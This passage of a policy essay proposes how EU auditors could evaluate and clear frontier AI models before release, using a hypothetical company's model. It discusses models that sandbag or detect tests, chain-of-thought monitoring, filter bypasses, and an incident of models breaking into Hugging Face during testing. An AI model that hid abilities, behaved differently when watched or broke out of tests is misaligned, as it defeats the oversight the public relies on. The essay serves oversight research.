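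A mandatory audit could not exempt providers that fail to find an auditor, because a shortage of auditors would then remove the duty in the years when it mattered most. If the AI Office assigned the auditor, Tarn would not have to search for one. Similarly safe models could get a shorter audit instead of an exemption, as long as someone other than Tarn made the comparison.

The Code does not specify how much income from one company amounts to financial dependence. The AI Office is working on more detailed requirements. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), it invited experts to discuss the independence and qualifications of evaluators that providers hire. Its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, also covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

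The supply of evaluators is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, so the 17 full-time staff in the calculation above would be about as many as Apollo employed in total. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards for such organisations, were all American or British.

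Private organisations can grow faster than a Commission unit because they can pay more and hire without following the Commission's procedures. Large accounting or testing firms could also bring in specialists as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in that case, a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit, including its conclusions.

A private auditor's access currently depends on what the provider agrees to. For a mandatory audit, the law should give assigned auditors the same access rights and confidentiality duties as the Commission. Otherwise, a provider such as Tarn could give one auditor the unfiltered model and another only the public version, and describe both reviews as audits.

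### California's registered auditors

California has begun to regulate private AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, which a legal briefing on Mondaq summarises. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

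To register, auditors describe their services, list any certifications and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. In each report, they must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards.

In California, an auditor may not take a job where a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. This ban is stricter than the EU's rule for appointed experts, which only requires the Commission to take past contracts into account. It is also narrower, because it covers only people who worked at the audited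 company, while the EU rule covers work for any provider.

Registration under AB 1405 mainly requires auditors to supply information, so it is little evidence of their competence. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential to help establish that competence. An auditor that shows the agency it has expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organisation. It must then report each year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer had such an audit is relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, but possibly also to look for a lenient one.

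An executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date by which the agency must open the register. The order also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

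The EU could adopt both levels but would have to make the second, a voluntary credential, mandatory. A voluntary credential makes sense when the audit is voluntary, but if the law forbids Tarn to release its model without an audit, every auditor on the list needs to have proved its competence first.

### Bodies modelled on notified bodies

EU product law already has a system for outside assessments. A national authority designates a private or public organisation as a notified body after checking its competence and independence. A manufacturer that needs an assessment usually chooses one of these bodies and pays it. Tarn might need a notified body for its face-identification product.

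Notified bodies would bring written procedures, professional insurance and long experience of handling trade secrets to AI audits. They are permanent organisations, and an authority can restrict or withdraw their designation if they do poor work. But experience of checking lifts or pacemakers does not teach them how to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities, so they would have to hire or subcontract the same few hundred people as everyone else. Designation also takes time, so this would probably be the slowest of the four options to start.

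National designation would also allow a country that wanted to attract AI business to approve lenient auditors, and Tarn could use one even if French officials had doubts. Christoph points out that the EU's data protection law suffered from fragmented enforcement by 27 national authorities, some short of resources, and that the AI Act avoids this for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the Commission. The same reasoning supports having the AI Office itself approve all auditors of systemic-risk models.

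The AI Office would then have to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body would approve auditors, inspect samples of their work and withdraw approval if necessary. The AI Office could fill this role with far fewer people than it would need to perform every audit itself. For example, it could reread the evidence behind one audit in five and repeat a few tests.

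### Why payment matters

Suppose Tarn asks three approved auditors for offers. One wants six weeks with the unfiltered model and interviews with the staff who designed the filter. The others would accept four weeks and rely on Tarn's own test logs. Tarn has a launch date to meet, so it picks one of the quicker firms. The careful auditor has lost a customer and will consider offering a less thorough audit next time. This is auditor shopping, and it can lower standards even when every firm involved is honest.

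The auditor that wins the contract would also like to audit Tarn 3, so it has an incentive to write a lenient report. Barring fees that depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues add that an evaluator may fear losing access to future models. They warn that competition for the audited companies' contracts can reduce auditing to "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

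As a safeguard, other fields often limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a limit would work for frontier AI, and the small number of potential clients supports their view. An auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. Only about 26 companies signed the Code of Practice in the first round, and not all of them make systemic-risk models. The market could therefore support at most three such auditors, unless they also had plenty of other work or several of them audited the same company.

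### Assignment, pooled funds and levies

The simplest remedy is for the AI Office to assign the auditor. It could draw one at random from the approved firms that have the right expertise, enough free staff and no conflict of interest. Tarn would still pay, at a published rate, but could no longer choose its auditor. But the auditor may still depend on Tarn to pay its bill. After an unfavourable report, Tarn could delay payment or dispute the number of hours.

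A pooled fund, run by the AI Office or another public body, would fix that. Tarn would pay the standard fee into the fund before the audit, and the fund would pay the auditor whatever the result. If the auditors found something worrying and needed more time, the fund could pay them straight away and settle the difference with Tarn later, so they would not have to negotiate with the company they were investigating.

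Providers would pay a levy every year, whether or not they release a model. It could fund things that no single audit would cover, such as training new auditors, developing tests and keeping enough staff available for busy months. Providers with few releases would partly subsidise those with many, which they may reasonably dislike.

Insurers could also pay auditors, and Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in this because insurers want accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover. A pandemic or an attack on several countries' power grids could cost far more than any policy would pay out, so an auditor working for an insurer might give too little attention to these systemic risks.

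Brundage and colleagues found little empirical research on these alternatives, declined to recommend one and called for progress by the end of 2026. The case for assignment and a pooled fund therefore rests mostly on the incentives they remove. But auditors would then depend on the AI Office for work and might write what they think it wants to hear. Random assignment would reduce this risk, as would a rule that the Office can remove an auditor from the list only for stated reasons that the auditor can challenge.

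Audits would cost little relative to the turnover of the largest companies. If a person-week costs €8,000, the 25 audits assumed above would cost €240,000 each in staff time, or €6 million a year in total. According to Christoph, a fine of 3% of turnover would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion. The €6 million for all 25 audits would be at most 0.002% of that turnover.

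Paying €240,000 for every new model could hurt a young company like Tarn. The EU could require the same standard of audit for everyone but charge each provider according to its turnover, using the levy to cover the rest. Tarn might then pay €40,000 for an audit that costs Google the full rate, and neither company would choose its auditor.

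## Conducting the audit before release

A thorough audit of Tarn 2 would probably take about three months. In that time, good auditors could find out what the model can do without its filter, how hard it is to get past the filter, and whether Tarn followed its own procedures. They could not prove that the filter never fails, and they might well miss a determined attempt by Tarn to deceive them. A deeper audit gives a more reliable conclusion, so the auditors should decide how deep to go before they start.

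### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would become possible. The estimates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after that date.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it should find | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
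| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, weak basic security | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027 |

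At AAL-1, auditors mostly use the model through an interface and take the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can remove all the safeguards, read samples of the training logs, rerun some of the company's tests and interview staff from several departments. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

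AAL-3 auditors would have every model's weights and would watch training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 should convince even a hostile government, for example under a treaty between the United States and China. It adds unannounced inspections and several audit teams that work independently of each other.

Brundage and colleagues consider neither of the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, feasible yet. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for all of a company's computing power, with cryptographic records of how the company used it. That is technically difficult, and so is explaining a model's behavior from its internals. AAL-4 also requires auditors to check that nobody has tampered with the chips, which may mean destroying a few to examine them. Even with the right technology, an AAL-3 audit would not fit into the weeks before a release, because the lead auditor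 has to follow the company for years.

AAL-2 is the sensible target for Tarn. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. An AAL-2 audit would cost far more than the €240,000 assumed in the earlier calculation, which would pay for a modest AAL-1 audit at best. At $1 million each, 25 audits a year would cost $25 million, which is still less than 0.01% of Alphabet's turnover.

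### Fixing the version and the criteria

The auditors need to know exactly what "Tarn 2" refers to. They should record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They should also record the model's standing instructions, its tools, the version and settings of the biological filter, and any rules that send some requests to a different model. The chat app and the developer interface may differ on several of these points, so each needs its own record.

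*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) shows that a model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name did not change, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. The paper also reports 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using an identifier that OpenAI supplies to indicate the configuration. None of the six was stable enough to rely on, including the dated versions that customers choose because they should stay fixed. A new identifier does not necessarily mean that the model behaves differently, but an outside auditor cannot easily tell whether it does.

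If Tarn tests one version in March and releases another in May, the hashes will differ. Auditors can compare hashes only if they have access to the servers. Without it, they can send the same few hundred prompts to both versions and check whether the answers differ by more than chance. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of check at AAL-2.

Next, the auditors and Tarn agree which risks the audit covers and what evidence would count against Tarn's claims. The audit should cover at least the Code's four risks. Whoever decides on clearance sets the standard for passing, but the auditors need to know it before they start.

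Leaving these choices to Tarn would weaken the audit even if Tarn were completely honest. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes one result of this freedom. Biological evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The evaluations also focus on the standard public release and pay less attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected customers may get a less restricted model.

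Tarn's two hundred laboratory-planning problems, even if they are good, would not show whether Tarn 2 can work out why an experiment failed, which might help an attacker more. The auditors should choose some tests themselves, keep those secret from Tarn, and write down their criteria for stopping in advance. The AI Office should be suspicious if the finished audit contains only tests that Tarn had already run, or if someone wrote the criteria after seeing the results.

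### Access to the model and the company

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand when it evaluates a model, each suited to different questions.

| Kind of access | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API) | What does the model do for customers, and how often does the filter fail? |
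| Internal access | Does Tarn have versions or tools that customers never see? |
| Source code | Does every request pass through the filter, including requests that the model's own tools generate? |
| Model weights | Is this the version Tarn will release? What can it do after a little extra training? |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version is actually running, and who could steal it? |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Does the model behave differently if the auditors change its instructions, memory or tools? |

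The Commission's decision must set a time limit and may set minimum speeds. If Tarn let the auditors send only 100 requests an hour, a 30,000-request test would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days without a break. The regulation also forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

Article 2 covers the model and the systems around it, but an audit also requires documents and interviews with staff. Article 91 of the AI Act already lets the Commission demand documentation and further information from a provider, as Mondaq explains. Article 2 does not mention staff interviews, so an audit law should add a right to them.

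Voluntary access can disappear at short notice. The UK's AI Security Institute normally tests new models before release under agreements with the developers. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Reports also said that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An EU audit law could penalise a company for refusing access, but an American company might still have to choose between obeying that law and following a request from the US government.

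Less dramatic problems are probably more common. Tarn might supply incomplete logs, or hand over the unfiltered model only in the final week. The auditors should record what they asked for, when they asked and what they received, and attach that record to their report.

Tarn has good reason to worry about its secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments that let auditors test a model without taking it away and prevent the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested such a system on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

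The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In a call for experts on 27 November 2026, the European Commission asked what these evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and how to resolve disputes over widening their investigation. Hungary has proposed something similar with EU safety teams, according to Martino Lena. Embedded auditors would already know the company and its systems when Tarn 2 finished training, which would save several weeks.

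### Testing dangerous capabilities

To learn how dangerous Tarn 2 could be, the auditors should test it without its filter and try hard to get its best performance, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker may give it more time, better tools or clearer instructions than the testers did.

The number of tokens a model may use on each task greatly affects its measured capability. The AI Security Institute measures cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It usually limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the institute's limited test set despite that cap. Without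 the cap, success rates would have been too high for the institute to calculate a reliable task length.

Suppose Tarn's staff found that the unfiltered Tarn 2 solved 140 of their 200 laboratory problems. The auditors also get 140, then allow the model ten times as many tokens and get 171. The model can solve at least 171 problems, and possibly more, since the score was still rising when they stopped. The auditors should keep increasing the token budget until the score levels off or they run out of money, and report the score at each budget. The result also depends on the auditors' skill, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the AI Office's plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications.

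Tests also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the tasks would be almost six times as long after a year, so the hardest problems in a year-old test might be easy for a new model. The institute therefore also uses simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. According to Help Net Security, the institute cautioned that these results do not show how well models would do against actively defended company systems.

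Such tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). After this and other incidents, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*. The auditors should therefore run Tarn 2's cyber tests on an isolated network, watched by someone who can stop the tests immediately. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns more generally that risks now emerge during development, before a release audit would normally begin.

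### Models that recognise a test

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with customers. Either would make the audit's results misleading, even if the auditors had plenty of time and excellent tests.

Auditors can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it intends to hide an ability from them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes this kind of monitoring as a unique but fragile opportunity for safety.

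That opportunity may not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might become harder. For example, if future models wrote out less of their reasoning, auditors would have less to read.

Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. If Tarn 2 fails a biology problem and writes nothing suspicious, the auditors cannot conclude that it lacks the ability. They need other evidence, such as whether it solves the problem after a little extra training or behaves differently in a setting that looks like ordinary customer use. A sudden jump in its score would be a warning sign.

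These checks can fail too. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Before auditors rely on a method, they should likewise test it on models they know are hiding something. They should also state in their report which conclusions depend on the model's written reasoning.

### Testing the safeguards

The next question is how well the filter works. Suppose the auditors send 300 independent harmful requests and the filter blocks them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

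(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the filter blocks all 300 test requests, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time on requests of this kind. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same bound, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 requests got through, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

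A 1% failure rate offers little protection against someone persistent, who would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the auditors write ten versions of each of 30 requests, they have 300 prompts. But if the filter treats all ten versions of a request alike, those prompts count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

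Attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they do not pick requests at random. They learn from each refusal, change whatever nearly worked, and share what succeeds. Once someone finds a prompt that reliably gets past the filter, the filter's failure rate on that prompt is close to 100%, whatever its average was in the test. This is why the university team could find eleven ways past Tarn's filter in a week even if the filter had blocked all 300 of the auditors' requests, and why more random trials would not fix the problem.

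The effort skilled people need to succeed is a better measure of resistance to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. Every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But the time the institute's experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

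For Tarn 2, the auditors should report how many people attacked the filter, how skilled they were, what access they had and how long they took. Tarn will want to fix the eleven weaknesses, and the testers should then try again, because the fixes have achieved very little if the testers can find a twelfth within an hour.

### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a formal certificate based on statistical testing. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then makes many small random changes to test inputs and scores how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. From these scores, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is within the authority's limit. If this method were applied to Tarn 2,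 the authority would have to state openly how much risk it accepts. Tarn currently decides the acceptable level of risk itself.

There is little evidence that the method would work for a model like Tarn 2. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's emergency-braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but do not test a real braking system. They cite earlier research in which the method came within 1% of exact calculations on small aviation networks of about 300 neurons.

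They also cite a test on language models with random typing errors. The estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the scores often failed to follow the normal distribution that the method's guarantee requires. When that happens, the method can give a good estimate but not a valid certificate. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, which are the main worry with Tarn's biological filter.

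The number of samples is another obstacle. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin of error t and a permitted chance of error α, it requires this many samples:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

A margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 150 million samples, compared with 30,000 failure-free trials under the simpler formula. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, more than anyone could run. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and might keep sufficiently safe systems from getting a certificate. The method could still help check how the filter copes with ordinary variations in wording, but it should not replace people who try to break the filter.

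### Security, governance and Tarn's own evidence

If someone steals the weights of Tarn 2, the filter no longer matters. The auditors therefore need the access logs, the results of an authorised break-in attempt, and a list of every person and system with access to the weights. The ten-person attack team described in the Code is a reasonable model for the break-in attempt. A common mistake is to check the security policy but not whether staff follow it. If the account of an engineer who left in January still works, the auditors should look much more closely, even if the policy looks excellent.

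They also need to look at Tarn's other models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly approve the safest product but miss a riskier one, such as a preview for partners or an internal tool with broader permissions. Records of how Tarn used its computing power can reveal models that nobody mentioned.

To assess governance, the auditors can use the detailed checklist in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

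An organisation chart is weak evidence of any of this. Auditors would do better to ask the person in charge of biological risk whether they could have delayed the launch, then look for a case where someone did delay one. If Tarn approved the risk assessment two days after announcing the release date, the assessment probably had little influence on the decision to release.

The auditors should then check the results that Tarn itself reported. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) identifies incomplete documentation and poor logging as major obstacles to AI audits, partly because developers in a fast-moving industry see documentation as slow and optional. If Tarn did not save the settings of an evaluation, nobody can repeat it, so the auditors should treat the result as missing, even if Tarn's staff remember that it was good.

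Rerunning every evaluation would take too long, so the auditors rerun a random sample. Suppose Tarn reports 40 evaluations and four of them are wrong. If the auditors repeat eight, they have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four. They could raise the odds by choosing more of the evaluations that matter most to Tarn's argument. They should also compare the report with the computing logs. If the logs show 55 evaluations, Tarn needs to explain what happened to the other 15.

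### Corrections and the audit report

Before the auditors finish, Tarn should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors. For example, it might point out that the auditors tested version 3.1 of the filter, while the release will use version 3.2. Tarn might also object that "easy to bypass" is unfair. That is a disagreement about the conclusion, so Tarn can put it in a written reply, but the auditors should not have to negotiate over it.

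Five working days would probably be enough for the company to request corrections to the draft audit report. The European Commission allows at least 21 days for comments on its preliminary findings when it is considering a fine, but a draft audit report does not impose a penalty. If a conclusion becomes milder in the final report without new evidence, the company has probably pressured the auditors. The auditors should therefore send the AI Office both versions and a list of the changes.

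According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit report should set out its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It should also list its validity conditions, which are the facts about the model and its safeguards that the conclusions depend on. Tarn's board and the AI Office would get the full text, and the public would get a version with the secrets removed. The public version should mark what was removed and say whether the omissions affect the conclusions, an idea the Commission raised in its November call.

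The conclusion needs careful wording because readers tend to remember it and forget its limits. No audit could establish that "Tarn 2 is safe." A better conclusion would be that four specialists needed 30 hours to find a general way past version 3.2 of the filter, and that the auditors had no access to Tarn's internal research models.

### How long the audit should take

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, even though the models were becoming harder to measure. The Code's four weeks per evaluation would cover only part of an audit.

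A realistic plan for Tarn 2 might take 12 weeks: two to freeze the version, agree the criteria and set up access; five to test capabilities; three to test the safeguards; and two for corrections and the report. This assumes that other members of the team examine security, governance and Tarn's own evidence at the same time. If Tarn changed the filter in week nine, the auditors would have to restart the safeguard tests, but the results from the unfiltered model would still be valid.

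The results usually show when an audit was too short. Testers may still be finding new ways past the filter on the last day, or capability scores may still be rising. If the deadline cannot move, the auditors should report a lower assurance level and list what they did not finish.

Tarn could shorten the wait by having the auditors agree the criteria, set up secure access and begin the interviews while Tarn 2 is still in training. Tarn would then have to hold the finished model back for about ten weeks.

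## Making the clearance decision

If the auditors report that four specialists needed 30 hours to get past Tarn's filter, someone still has to set a standard for how long is enough and decide whether Tarn 2 meets it. Under the Code of Practice, Tarn does both. Under a clearance regime, the AI Office would be the natural body to decide, using a standard published in advance. It should get a second opinion before refusing a model, because even a fairly good audit may fail a greater number of sound models than flawed ones.

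### How signatories decide now

Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the four risks they always have to assess. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For biological risk, Tarn might define one tier for explaining textbook methods, another for helping a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and a third for guiding a beginner through the whole process. In its framework, Tarn must set out which safeguards each tier would need and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

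When Tarn applies these tiers, its safety margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that people get around. But the Code lets each signatory set the tier boundaries and the size of the margin, and a risk estimate can be as simple as "moderate". Two companies could therefore get the same test results and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code. Tarn must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it may answer that none do.

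### Standards an authority could apply

With a fixed capability limit, the AI Office might refuse any model that solves more than 150 of the 200 laboratory problems without its filter. Companies would know the limit before they started training, and the Office would have to treat them all alike. But Tarn 2 solved 140 problems when Tarn's staff tested it and 171 when the auditors allowed it ten times as many tokens, so it would pass one test and fail the other. The Office would also have to refuse a model over the limit however good its filter was.

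A limit on how often the filter fails would also be fragile, because a model close to the limit could pass or fail depending on how testers format their prompts. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor formatting changes.

A margin of safety helps with errors that the Office can anticipate. The extra tokens raised Tarn 2's score by 22%. If the Office had only the cheaper test and expected a similar rise, it would have to lower the limit:

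150 / 1.22 ≈ 123

The Office could use a narrower margin after a more thorough audit, which would give Tarn a reason to hand over the unfiltered model early. The Office would still have to judge how wide the margin should be, and a very wide margin would block harmless models.

The Office could also compare Tarn 2 with models already on the market. If Tarn 2 offers attackers nothing new, refusing it would do little good. But this standard can drift, as it can under the Code's exemption for similarly safe models, which disregards minor gains in ability. If each new model scores 3% higher than the last and becomes the reference for the next, after ten steps the score is 34% higher than the original, although no single step looked important. A careless release by a competitor would also lower the standard for everyone.

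A clearance law should therefore allow comparison only with models that have passed a full audit. It should also require a faster response than the Code does when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. The Code gives the signatory six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

The last option is to judge the provider's whole argument, which engineers call a safety case. Tarn might argue that its filter holds skilled attackers off for 30 hours, and that its staff detect and ban such attackers within ten hours. The Office would look for the weakest step in the argument. If Tarn's staff monitor only the chat app, the argument fails for the developer interface, even if every individual test went well. A safety case can cover new kinds of safeguards that fixed limits weren't designed for. But the result is harder for a company to predict, two reviewers may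 disagree, and good writing can make weak evidence harder to notice.

The Office would probably do best to set a few fixed limits, with margins, that no argument can override, and to judge everything else through the safety case. It would use comparison with another model only to shorten the audit.

### Who sets the line

Providers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. They have a reasonable claim to set the standard themselves, since they know their models best and can revise a framework much faster than the EU can revise a law, but they profit from a release while other people bear most of the risk of an attack.

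Levy and Perl argue that a public authority must make this choice, because testing cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. They compare it to setting a speed limit, where the authority implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. For a clearance regime, Parliament and the member states could set the general standard in the law. The Commission could set the figures after a public consultation and advice from the scientific panel, and review them every year.

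The authority also has to decide what its figures apply to. Levy and Perl propose dividing an overall limit among different conditions, weighting the failure rate in each by how often it occurs. Suppose the filter may miss at most 1 in 5,000 harmful requests. The chat app receives 90% of them and misses 1 in 10,000, while the developer interface receives 10% and misses 1 in 1,000:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

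The average failure rate is just within the limit of 0.0002. The average is a sensible measure for accidents, which happen wherever the users are. But an attacker would send every request through the developer interface, where the failure rate is five times the limit. For deliberate misuse, each way of reaching the model should have to meet the limit separately.

### The possible decisions

If the Office could only clear or refuse a model, it would have to refuse models that need only a small correction, or clear them and hope the company makes it. Five outcomes would cover most cases.

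| What the audit finds about Tarn 2 | Decision | What Tarn may do |
|---|---|---|
| The safety case holds, with enough margin | Clearance | Release the audited version with its tools and filter |
| The case holds only if Tarn watches for repeated attacks | Clearance with conditions | Release it, monitor both the app and the interface, and report monthly |
| The filter works in the chat app but not in the developer interface | Limited release | Open the chat app to everyone and the interface only to vetted customers |
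| The auditors got the unfiltered model only in the final week | Request for more evidence | Wait while the auditors test for three more weeks |
| The filter gives way within an hour and Tarn has no fix | Refusal | Keep this version off the market and apply again with a better one |

Conditional clearance gets a useful model to customers sooner, but an overworked authority may attach conditions it never checks. Each condition should therefore have a deadline and a measurable result. Limited release has a precedent in the Code, which lists staged access as a possible safeguard. A company can start with vetted users and admit more as its monitoring shows that the model behaves well. A limited release, like a pilot with named partners, should have an end date, or customers will come to depend on a model that never got full clearance.

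A request for more evidence should list everything that is missing. Otherwise the Office could keep sending Tarn new questions and block the model indefinitely without ever refusing it. A refusal is fairer because it comes with reasons that Tarn can dispute.

### How often a failed audit is wrong

Audits make mistakes in both directions. Imagine 100 models, of which five have a flaw serious enough to disqualify them. The audit catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones:

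Flawed models that fail: 5 × 0.8 = 4

Sound models that fail: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

On average, the audit fails 13.5 models, of which only four (30%) have the flaw. It passes 86.5, including one flawed model. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI audits. But the pattern is common when serious flaws are rare, because even a small error rate among many sound models produces many false alarms.

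If the Office refused every model that failed, about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. A second team should therefore check each failure before the Office refuses a model. If the second team has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 3.2 of the four flawed models and 0.95 of the 9.5 sound ones. Refusals fall from 13.5 to about 4.2, and 77% of them are correct.

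The second review also wrongly clears 0.8 flawed models that the first audit had caught, which raises the number of flawed models on the market from 1 to 1.8. To avoid this, the Office should not clear a model just because the second team disagrees with the first. It could ask for more evidence, or allow a limited release while the teams work out why their results differ. The second team should also run some tests of its own, because it will probably repeat the first team's mistakes if it only rereads their logs.

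The results change a great deal when flaws are more common:

| Flawed models per 100 | Models that fail | Share of failures that are correct | Models that pass | Flawed models among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 7% | 89.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 30% | 86.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 24 | 67% | 76 | 4 |
| 40 | 38 | 84% | 62 | 8 |

With these error rates, a model that fails its audit is more likely to be flawed than sound once more than one model in nine is flawed. Above that level, wrongly cleared models are the bigger worry. If five models in 100 are flawed, re-auditing every model that passed takes 86.5 audits on average and catches 0.8 flawed models. If 40 are flawed, it takes 62 audits and catches 6.4. The Office should therefore track how often second reviews and later incidents reveal a mistake, and assign its reviewers to wherever the most mistakes are found.

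### The precedent in Article 75(1e)

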